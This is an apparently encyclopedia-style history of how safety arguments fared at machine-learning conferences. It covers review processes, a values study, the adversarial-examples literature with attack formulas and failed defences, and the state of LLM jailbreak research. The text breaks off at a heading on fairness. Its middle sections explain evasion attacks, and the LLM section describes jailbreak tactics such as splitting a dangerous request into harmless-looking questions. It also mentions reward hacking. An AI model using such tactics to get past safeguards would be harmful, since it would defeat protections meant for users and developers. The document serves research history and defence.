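# How safety arguments have been received at machine-learning conferences

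## How machine-learning conferences judge papers, and what can happen to a warning

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a person wrote. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the three most influential are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Most papers at all three are about making AI systems perform better, so they are *capability venues*. For more than a decade, some researchers have also used them to make *safety arguments*, claims that AI systems may cause harm, offered as a reason to change what the field studies or builds. Some researchers warn that an attacker can fool a model, others that it discriminates, that nobody can explain its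 decisions, or that it may pursue goals its designers never intended.

The conferences have grown a great deal. About 600 scientists attended the first NeurIPS in 1987, which published 90 papers. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 papers in the main track of the 2026 edition, compared with 6,352 at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR.

### From submission to decision

NeurIPS (2026) has a handbook describing how it judges papers for its main track, the part of the conference that publishes ordinary research. Authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, plus references, appendices and a checklist covering topics such as reproducibility and societal impact. Reviewers, many of whom also have papers under review, bid for the submissions they want to read. Each reviewer rates a paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives it an overall score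 from 1 to 6. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, then writes a first assessment and tells the authors what might change the outcome. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the reply, and the area chair makes a decision and goes through it with a senior area chair. ICML and ICLR use much the same process.

ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference. Some 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each, and the conference accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4%. The acceptance rate was higher among papers that stayed in the process. Authors withdrew 5,042 submissions and the organisers rejected another 779 for breaking rules. Of the 13,763 papers that got a decision, about 39% were accepted. NeurIPS is similarly large and selective. It accepted 24.52% of 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process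 from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

A warning can also reach a conference without passing main-track review. Workshops are side meetings on a single theme, proposed by outside researchers. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, using criteria that included fitness for the conference, likely impact and the quality of organisers and speakers. Each workshop usually issues its own call for papers. Many do not formally publish the papers they accept, so authors can submit the same work to the main track later. When a workshop is accepted, the conference organisers probably think its topic belongs there, but main-track reviewers might still reject its papers. Invited talks do not go through paper review. Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social effects, gave a NeurIPS keynote in 2017 called *The Trouble with Bias*. NeurIPS and ICML have more recently added separate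 tracks for position papers, which argue for a view about the field instead of reporting a new method or result.

### What the venues reward

The official criteria measure a paper's importance mostly by its effect on AI research. To earn an "accept" at NeurIPS, a paper needs "high potential value on at least one sub-area of AI" or a moderate-to-high impact on several. Someone who warns of harm to people outside the field must also show why that harm matters to some part of the field. But the handbook tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations and possible damage, and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) invites close study of the limits of existing methods. Reviewers can refer a paper to an ethics committee, but its members can only comment, and only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, in extreme cases. The handbook also acknowledges to area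 chairs that "Unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't."

Part of the difficulty may be that some claims are harder for a busy reviewer to check than others. Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, point out that a reviewer can run an experiment to test the claim that a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) is flawed, while judging the claim that the field should prioritize some new problem requires a forecast of where research is going. Reviewers short of time would probably prefer claims they can test, and authors would learn to write papers that make such claims. This is a conjecture, and the two kinds of claim got nearly identical ratings in the position papers that Yang and colleagues examined. If the preference exists, its main effect may come before submission, when authors decide what to write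 up.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to establish what the field values in practice. The researchers took the 100 most highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every property that a sentence treated as desirable in machine-learning research. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, so that they would notice any that appeared, and added other values as they found them. After merging near-synonyms, they had 59 values. They also graded each paper on two four-point scales, one for how well it connected its project to a social need and one for how far it discussed possible harm.

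Performance appeared most often, in 96% of papers, followed by generalisation, meaning that a method works on new data or tasks (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Most papers (68%) did not mention a societal need, while 17% named one without explaining the connection, 11% explained it somewhat and 4% did so rigorously. Of the 100 papers, 98 did not mention harm, one mentioned the possibility and one discussed it. The 98 included work on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in video.

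To check the coding, two annotators independently read 40% of the papers. Their agreement on the values of a given paper was only moderate (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It was better on the scales for societal need (0.60) and harm (0.79), and Birhane and colleagues found substantial agreement on which values were most common. Another team might well produce a different list of 59 values, but it would be very unlikely to find that the silent papers, 98 by this count, were a minority.

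The sample is a bigger limitation. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose highly cited papers because such papers reflect and shape what a field admires, and they did not present the percentages as estimates for all papers. But citations come after acceptance and show what other researchers found useful. The study has no comparison group of rarely cited or rejected papers, so it cannot show whether discussing harm makes a paper less likely to be accepted, whether it reduces later citations, or whether few researchers tried to discuss harm. The sample would also miss a warning that reviewers accepted but few researchers cited. It ends in 2019, before NeurIPS began asking authors for statements of broader impact.

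A newer study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), covers many more papers in less detail. Jiang and colleagues collected 226,600 abstracts from 86 computer-science venues between 2013 and 2022, without selecting for citations. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values and used them to build and test word-list classifiers, which did reasonably well (F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, ran from 0.71 to 0.88 out of 1). AI subfields such as computer vision again stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, so the high ranking of these values does not seem to result from studying only famous papers. Over the decade, seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as researchers stating their values more clearly.

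That study cannot be used to check the finding about harm, because it relied on abstracts, which are written to promote a paper, and authors who discuss risks usually do so near the end. Birhane and colleagues had also tried automatic labelling and found that it favoured easily spotted values over those expressed indirectly. The evidence of silence about harm still comes from 100 famous papers, the latest from 2019.

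### Four outcomes

A warning can start a *research programme*, a sustained line of work with shared problems, methods and measures of progress. For example, Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues demonstrated adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. These demonstrations, which Yang and colleagues date to 2014, led to a subfield on making models robust.

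In *absorption*, developers adopt the methods that researchers devised to address a concern, whether or not they share the concern. Companies now routinely train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Christiano and colleagues demonstrated this technique in 2017, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it at the scale of a deployed product in 2022.

*Separation* occurs when people who share a concern move much of their work to their own venues. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gives two examples, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Birhane and colleagues published their study of NeurIPS and ICML papers at FAccT.

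The last outcome is *dismissal*, in which the field rejects or ignores a concern as false, premature or someone else's responsibility. Birhane and colleagues say that work on the values of machine learning is often dismissed because it seems remote from prestigious research and contains few numbers.

One concern can have several of these outcomes. Researchers turned fairness into a mathematical constraint that capability venues would publish, and they also built a separate conference around it. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers but those of rejected papers only if the authors opt in, so most rejected warnings leave no public record. Warnings that people decided not to write leave no record at all. Any history of safety arguments will therefore tend to overcount the ones that had some success.

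### Framing and its rivals

*Framing* an argument here means choosing which problem to present it as, whose vocabulary to use and what kind of evidence to bring. If a vision system misreads a defaced road sign, one author might present this as a security hole, another as a failure to generalise, and a third as a reason to keep the car off the road. The facts are the same in each case, but the second version appeals to generalisation, which 89% of the papers in the Birhane sample valued, while the third appeals to a societal need, and about two-thirds of the papers never mentioned one.

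The standard example from AI safety is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits it with operationalising the worries of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines more capable than people. Operationalising a broad concern means turning it into something researchers can measure or optimise. *Concrete Problems* listed five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. A large technical literature followed, though this alone does not show that the new framing produced it.

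Sociologists have a theory that explains why one should hesitate. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, study groups that pursue a research programme against resistance from their colleagues, and they draw on failed movements as well as successful ones. They offer four propositions:

- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers have a grievance against the main tendencies of their field.
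- It is more likely to succeed when it has access to key resources, such as jobs, money and prestige.
- It does better the more it can reach places where members have sustained contact with possible recruits, such as laboratories, departments and conferences.
- Its success depends on members framing their ideas in ways that resonate with the concerns of people already in the field.

Framing is one of four conditions, and the other three tend to change along with it. *Concrete Problems* illustrates this. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists other developments from the same period. The Centre for Human-Compatible AI dates from August 2016. In January 2017 a conference at Asilomar in California led to a set of AI principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. DeepMind set up an ethics and society group that October, and the AI Now Institute followed in November. Within about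 a year and a half of the reframing in *Concrete Problems*, the concern had also gained posts, prestige and places to meet. Recruitment also went on outside the conferences. An ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), describes online forums, forecasting platforms, prize competitions and close personal networks. More people with more money would probably have written more safety papers under almost any description of the problem.

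The systems also changed. A failure that was hypothetical one year may be easy to demonstrate a few years later, and a reviewer who accepts the later paper may be responding to the demonstration rather than the paper's vocabulary. Success can also lead to technical language, because a concern that has won funding attracts technically minded researchers, who describe it in technical terms. Historians who say a framing won because it was "resonant" risk circular reasoning unless they have evidence, independent of the outcome, that the audience responded to it.

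Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, interviewed Frickel for *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014). Frickel said that a single case, however rich, does not yield general knowledge, and asked for studies that compare disciplines, countries and periods. He also argued that an idea must be good to win but needs champions who organise support for it, and he rejected the view that science is driven mainly by the best new ideas.

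*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (Understanding Society, 2014) objects that the theory lists conditions that help a movement but does little to explain how particular institutions, networks and resources produced a particular change. A detailed history can help here by showing that a reviewer raised an objection, that the authors recast the problem, and that the objection then went away. It cannot show what would have happened if the authors had kept the original wording and the money and recruits had arrived anyway. To learn that, one would want the same concern presented to similar readers at the same time in two framings or, failing that, a case in which the framing changed but the resources did not.

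## How adversarial examples became a measurable contest

The history of adversarial examples is fairly close to a test of how researchers respond to the same concern framed in two ways. In 2013 two groups independently developed nearly the same method for making a trained classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) give wrong answers. One group described it as an attack on security software, the other as a puzzling property of neural networks, the layered models behind most recent AI. The second description led to a surge of research at capability venues. The groups also differed in where they worked, where they published and which systems they studied, so the comparison is far from controlled, but enough evidence survives to test some of the explanations against each other.

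### Attacks on spam filters

The security work began with email. A simple spam filter gives each word a weight, positive if typical of spam and negative if typical of ordinary mail, and blocks a message if the total is too high. In *Wild Patterns*, a talk on twenty years of this research, Biggio (2025) gives the example of an investment advert that scores +6 when anything above zero counts as spam. The spammer changes "start" and "bang" to "St4rt" and "b4ng", which the filter does not recognise, and the score drops to +3. The spammer then adds "campus", which has a weight of −4, so the score falls to −1 and the message gets through.

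Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated this contest as a game. Each message that gets through earns the spammer money, but each change to it costs some of those earnings, because a heavily altered advert no longer sells the product. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that lowers the filter's score below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the message will earn. Dalvi and colleagues showed how to compute this strategy and build a filter that accounts for it. In their spam experiments, that filter did far better than a standard one.

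Earlier work assumed that the spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and devised efficient ways for an attacker to learn enough about a filter to beat it. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they built two common kinds of filter from 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. A spammer could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer, or 30 if able to test messages on the filter. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them. The more accurate of the two filters gave some words much larger negative weights, which could help any attacker who found those words.

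In 2006 Barreno and colleagues generalised the problem in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which sorted attacks by whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only with the inputs to a finished system. This distinction became the basis of later *threat models*, statements of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can change. In 2007 NIPS (now NeurIPS) hosted a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), the survey from which the 2025 talk took its title, cites these events as proof that the field was well established long before 2014.

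Some researchers once hoped that more complicated classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear malware detector, one whose score was not a simple weighted sum, worked for only 0.025% of malicious files. The same attack had a 50% success rate against a linear detector. Biggio and colleagues suspected that the attack was the wrong one for a nonlinear target. Their alternative used the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each feature of the input changes. An attacker can follow the gradient step by step towards a "harmless" verdict while keeping changes to the input within a set limit.

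The attack worked against nonlinear detectors, including neural networks, and against classifiers of handwritten digits. The attacker did not need to know the target's inner workings. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute detector on 100 files, attacked it, and found that the altered files would probably also get past the real detector, which had learned from 500. They published the work in September 2013 at ECML, a European machine-learning conference.

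### A surprising property of deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which appeared at ICLR 2014, came to the same failure from another direction. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to interpret what deep networks, those with many layers, had learned. They took an image x that a network f classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would produce it:

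minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the geometric length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. For every network and every image they tried, the researchers found a change that was very hard to see, though they had expected to have to alter the object or its background visibly. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", including one of a school bus.

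Random noise did much less damage than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on entirely different examples, so the failure was not specific to one training run.

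Szegedy and colleagues presented their result as evidence about learning, and their introduction doesn't mention an attacker, costs or a threat model. Researchers had assumed that a network that does well on new images would also give the same answer to two nearly identical ones, but it did not. This is a claim about generalisation, one of the values that Birhane and colleagues found most often in highly cited papers. The result also suggested a way to improve performance. When Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training data for a small digit classifier, its error was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained without them and about 1.3% with dropout, a standard technique for improving generalisation.

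Biggio and Roli accept that the two discoveries were independent, but they complain that deep-learning researchers later rediscovered results the security field already had. These included attacks through a substitute model and attacks that follow the gradient in many small steps. Some researchers even presented evading malware detectors as a new threat.

Biggio and Roli have an interest in the question of priority, since some of the neglected work was theirs, but independent evidence supports their complaint. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* records a discussion in a machine-learning reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. The presenter wondered whether other kinds of classifier had the same weakness and suggested that someone try a support vector machine, then a very common type. Biggio and colleagues had published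 that experiment fourteen months earlier.

The neglect had practical consequences. Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change that would cause an error, a sensible way to study a network's sensitivity. A real attacker would instead use the whole permitted change to make the error as certain as possible, and security researchers tested their systems against that stronger attacker. Many early defences for deep networks were designed to stop the smallest changes, and Biggio and Roli note that several failed against Carlini and Wagner's high-confidence attacks.

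### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that a reader can check by hand. Take a classifier whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values, w·x. If an attacker adds a change η to the image, the output becomes w·x + w·η. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. The most effective choice is to raise every value whose weight is positive by ε and lower every value whose weight is negative by ε. All the small effects then push in the same direction, and the output moves by

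ε × m × n

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. If the average weight is 0.01 and ε is 1/255 of the full brightness range, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the output moves by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. If the output is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, this is enough to take a classifier from 95% confidence in the right answer to 95% confidence in the wrong one.

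Random changes mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same magnitude, a random change typically moves the output by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than the best possible change of the same size. The effect also depends on the number of pixels. In a digit image with 784 values, the best possible change of 1/255 per value would move the output by only 0.03.

Deep networks do not compute a simple weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one. Designers build networks from parts that are linear or nearly so, because such networks are easier to train. If that is right, one gradient calculation should be enough to find a damaging change:

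η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss that training tries to reduce, θ is the network's parameters and y is the correct label. The formula changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It took a single step, whereas Szegedy and colleagues' search had required a lengthy optimisation for each image. With changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range, it made one digit classifier get 89.4% of images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors. In the best-known example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though the two images look the same.

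The linear explanation of adversarial examples has not held up as well as the attack method based on it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's central assumption that a network behaves linearly near an image. Many networks are made of flat pieces joined at creases, and the researchers could calculate where a straight line from one image to another crosses a crease. If the assumption were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece, but they usually did not. There were also significantly more creases in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The researchers suggest that the explanation remained popular because attacks based on it worked so well.

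### A score for robustness

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their fast attack in training. At each step, the network learned from ordinary images and from adversarial versions generated to fool it as it then was. Its error on adversarial images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more. Accuracy on ordinary digits also improved. After some adjustments, the average error on them was 0.782%, slightly below the best previous result on that version of the test, though the difference was not statistically significant. The paper therefore offered a conference focused on capabilities a benchmark score on par with the best, as well as a warning about security.

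Researchers later settled on a general form of this training, which Biggio writes roughly as follows:

minimise over w: Σᵢ max { ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δᵢ; w)) : ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε }

In the formula's inner step, an imaginary attacker picks the change δᵢ to each training image xᵢ that makes the network's loss ℓ, its measure of error, as large as possible. The condition ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The outer step then adjusts the network's weights w to reduce the total loss on those worst cases. In practice, a computer alternates between the two steps. Biggio credits Madry and colleagues, at ICLR 2018, with the first version of this method that withstood many different attacks. Dalvi and colleagues had already used the underlying idea when they retrained a spam filter against simulated spammers.

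Fixing the perturbation budget, ε, gave researchers a common way to score defences. A researcher chooses a standard set of images and a standard budget, such as 8/255 for photographs or 0.3 for digits, runs an attack on every test image, and reports the network's robust accuracy, which is the share of images it still classifies correctly. Different research groups could now compare their defences and claim improvements of a few points in new papers.

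Shared software made this even easier. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a package that runs the fast gradient sign method with a single command and lets the user set ε. A larger ε makes errors more likely but the alteration easier for a person to notice. A student could download the package and take part within a day.

### Why the subject took off in 2014

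Capability venues were already open to security arguments. ICML published a paper on evading spam filters in 2006 and one on corrupting training data in 2012, which later won the conference's test-of-time award. The 2007 NIPS workshop gave such arguments another venue. But none of this produced growth on the scale that followed Szegedy's paper. By late 2017, Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers in just two years.

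The standing of the 2014 authors probably helped. Szegedy and colleagues worked at Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal, and Frickel and Gross would expect a challenge from high-status researchers to do better. But before it turned to adversarial examples, their paper also reported that individual units in a network seem no more meaningful than random combinations of units. That finding had the same authors, the same venue and some of the same networks, yet it does not seem to have set off a comparable rush. The earlier authors were not all outsiders, either. Meek was at Microsoft Research and had the email of Hotmail users to work with.

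The rise of deep learning fits the timing better. AlexNet won the field's main image-recognition competition in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to switch to deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues then showed that AlexNet had the flaw. ICLR's readers were the researchers who had just adopted these networks, so they had more reason to care about this flaw than about one in spam filters. Szegedy and colleagues also found the flaw in simple linear classifiers but, as Goodfellow and colleagues complained, people often thought it was specific to deep networks.

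Vivid images must also have mattered. Anyone can see the mistake when a classifier labels a school bus an ostrich, whereas a spam message with thirty extra words just looks odd. Biggio and colleagues had pictures in 2013, including a handwritten 3 that a classifier mistook for a 7, but a blurry digit is less striking than a photograph. This explanation is hard to separate from the previous one, because a system's failures on photographs are surprising only if it is usually good at recognising them.

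The perturbation budget came after Szegedy's paper, so it cannot explain the first burst of interest. It was also not entirely new, since the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues already had a maximum permitted change. Security researchers recommended plotting accuracy against every level of change instead of choosing one. The new development by 2015 was the combination of an attack that needed very little computation, image collections that everybody already used, and a habit of quoting a single number. It seems likely that deep learning brought the attention and that the common score then made follow-up papers easy to write. The framing of Szegedy and colleagues suited readers who cared about deep networks, but there is no record of how those readers would have reacted to the same images, misclassified as ostriches, in a paper about security.

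### Defences that failed

Anyone can recompute a model's ordinary accuracy on a fixed set of images, but robust accuracy depends on how hard the attacker tries, and the people proposing a defence usually choose the attack. An attack can fail because there is no adversarial example within the budget or because it missed one, so the reported figure is only an upper limit on the true one. Computing the exact figure is NP-hard, which in practice makes it unmanageable for large networks.

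Many published defences turned out to be much weaker than reported. Athalye and colleagues tested defences from ICLR 2018, all of which had passed the conference's review. They found that most relied on gradient obfuscation, as Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. Such a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by making it vanish or by adding randomness, so a standard attack stalls. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who adapts the method can find them. By mid-2018, three papers by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown that 18 defences in total were less robust than claimed. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues tested 13 more and again found that attacks tailored to each defence could defeat it.

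Some of the errors came from ordinary software bugs. Biggio reports that widely used libraries contained faulty versions of a standard attack, so researchers could underestimate the danger without doing anything obviously wrong. In one case he presents, a defence appeared to keep 94% accuracy under attack, but its accuracy fell to 0% once the attack was fixed.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe a warning sign that reviewers could have looked for. They call it hardness inversion, and it occurs when a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. This should never happen, because an attacker with more knowledge or freedom can always imitate one with less. Several papers reported such results, which meant that the stronger attack had not been run properly.

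These failures make the count of published defences a poor measure of progress, but they came to light because the rules were explicit. Athalye and colleagues could show that a defence's stated accuracy was false under its stated budget, which nobody could have done with a general promise to make networks safer. However, in 2018 the digit classifier of Madry and colleagues was still unbroken under the rules it was built for, despite many attempts, and Eykholt and colleagues still regarded training on adversarial examples as the simplest method that measurably helps.

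### Which attackers keep to the budget?

Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, objected to the rules of this contest. They looked at more than fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same set-up in all of them. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only within a small limit. Many of the papers justified this set-up on security grounds, though the research had started from an observation with no security motive. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, but could not find a convincing example.

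The usual example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. A vandal could more easily cover the sign or knock it over, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture to try to get past a copyright filter, because their viewers do not mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Even for attackers who do want to escape notice, the budget is a poor measure of what people can see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a person, but it changes many pixel values and can easily exceed the budget.

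Gilmer and colleagues tested their objection on Madry's digit classifier. When they let an attacker change an image's background freely, as long as the digit stayed readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. They also tried drawing a single line across each image at a random angle. This attack required no knowledge of the network, and half the time it found an error within six tries.

Gilmer and colleagues also argued that a defence can make a system easier to attack. An attacker who is free to choose any input can submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, and many defences make such errors more common. In one comparison they reproduce, a defence justified its loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and stayed within the assumed limit on how much they could alter a picture.

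Gilmer and colleagues explain that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the budget to define a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and had hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. In a separate note in the 2018 critique, Goodfellow defended work on small changes as basic research that might later help with security. Unlike some of his co-authors, he thought ordinary test images were often no more realistic than adversarial ones.

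If attackers can beat a classifier with tiny changes, they can also beat it when larger changes are allowed, so a classifier must at least resist tiny changes to resist larger ones. That is a good reason to keep the test, but a weaker one for more than fifty papers to use it as their main or only measure, especially when the hoped-for protection against other attacks had not appeared. By 2018 the most successful methods trained classifiers directly against changes within the test's size limit, and Gilmer and colleagues saw no sign that these methods protected against other kinds of attack.

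### Language models, where there is no obvious budget

When researchers turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, they lost most of what had made the contest measurable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that the field now studies problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They first circulated the argument in 2025 and published it under its present title at ICML 2026. Two of the four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had led much of the testing that exposed weak defences for image classifiers.

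A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developers tried to prevent. Its success is harder to measure than that of an attack on an image classifier, which had to cause a wrong label while changing the image by no more than a fixed amount. Someone has to decide whether the model's answer is harmful, and non-experts find it hard to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. The attacker also has no natural limit, since harmful output is unacceptable whatever the prompt looked like. Researchers have considered attackers who role-play, send very long inputs or retrain the model.

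Finding the worst case has also become harder. Text consists of separate words and symbols, so an attacker cannot change it in small steps along a gradient, as with pixel values. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than automatic methods do. A low success rate for an automatic attack may therefore be very weak evidence that a model is robust, a problem that also affected robust accuracy but is now worse.

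The scoring is sometimes circular, because researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score even if both miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a result from one month may be impossible to reproduce the next. Rando and colleagues find similar difficulties in five other areas, including attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

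Rando and colleagues answer several objections. The most interesting is that the field has finally started on the right problem. On this view, the old budget was convenient but unrealistic, and research on language models looks less tidy because it deals with real attackers. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a serious weakness in a real system is useful even when nobody can define harm precisely. But they think such work should be kept separate from scientific study, which needs narrow, formal problems like the old one. They argue that if researchers cannot solve those, there is little hope of solving the vaguer ones.

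Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images. An image classifier has to recognise guacamole when it is there and never see it in a picture of a cat, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers. The reply is that a chatbot can give the same answer in too many ways to block them all. For example, a user can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers.

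Developers can also point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, and that companies surround them with filters and other safeguards. Rando and colleagues grant that this protects users and that the trend may be real, so their title claims more than their argument does. But they deny that there has been progress in the worst case, because a determined attacker can still get harmful output from most models. They also worry that layers of undisclosed safeguards prevent outsiders from testing how well the whole system works. Whether one sees progress depends largely on whether one cares about typical misuse or about rare attacks with severe consequences, which matter more as models become more capable.

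In 2024, Eykholt and colleagues had already argued that work on defences had stalled, but they blamed the standards that reviewers apply. Reviewers let researchers who propose attacks assume almost unlimited access to a system, but expect those who propose defences to show that a model on its own can withstand every present and future attack. In one paper they examine, a hospital employee evades software that looks for improper access to patient records. Even the weaker attacker in that paper would need details of about 24,700 record requests in a week, while a doctor seeing patients every day would observe about 140. A real hospital could also notice someone sending thousands of strange queries to its security software. Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to count such ordinary precautions as part of the defence.

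This is partly compatible with the argument of Rando and colleagues, since both groups want researchers to state who the attacker is. But one group would then study narrower problems about models, while the other would study whole systems, which are harder to compare and often secret.

In his 2025 talk, Biggio is nearly as gloomy about the long run. He sees only small progress after more than twenty years of work on well-defined problems, and he calls security for language models ill-defined. But he thinks better models can help where inputs are simple and attackers have limited options. In his group's work on software that blocks malicious database commands, for example, training for robustness raised the software's resistance to altered attacks from 40% to more than 90%. An altered command still has to work, which limits the attacker's changes in a way that the perturbation budget for images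 never did.

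## How fairness became a mathematical constraint and then a separate conference

Most research on adversarial examples used one score that most of the field accepted. Researchers worried about discrimination by computer systems also defined their goal mathematically, but they produced several definitions of fairness and soon proved that a system can rarely satisfy all of them. Some of these researchers also helped build a separate conference, which published audits, legal analysis and criticism of the definitions themselves.

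### Fairness in testing, 1964–1976

Several of the formulas were decades old. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers and by universities that received federal money, and critics soon asked whether these institutions' tests were unfair to Black applicants. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed.

In 1966 T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. She took the line that best predicts college grades from test scores and called the test biased for a group if that group's grades were consistently higher or lower than the line predicted. She checked the SAT, a college entrance test, at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Critics replied that a test can pass this check and still lead colleges to make different mistakes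 about different groups, such as rejecting a larger share of the capable applicants from a group with lower average grades.

In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people a test selects to people who would succeed should be the same for every group. Richard Darlington then expressed all the competing definitions in terms of correlations, and proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or success is unrelated to group membership. Thorndike's definition lay midway between two others, but Darlington doubted that this would settle the dispute, because psychometricians were "not in the habit of agreeing on important definitions or theorems by compromise". In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that, in each group, a test should pass the same share of the people who would succeed.

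A leading journal of educational measurement devoted its March 1976 issue to test fairness. Research on definitions of fairness then almost stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell think this was because the definitions expressed different values, which statistics could not decide between, and because researchers lost sight of what courts, politicians and the public needed. Cole later called the results disappointing because nobody had found an agreed way to tell whether a test was fair. A narrower technique survived, which checks whether people of equal ability from different groups are equally likely to answer a particular question correctly. Test companies could run this check on their own scores and remove questions that failed it, and they still do.

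Fairness was measurable by 1973, but the research programme faded within a few years. Hutchinson and Mitchell, who wanted machine-learning researchers to avoid the same fate, do not test their explanation against others, such as a loss of funding. Even so, the episode casts doubt on the idea that a concern succeeds once it becomes measurable.

### A workshop at NIPS

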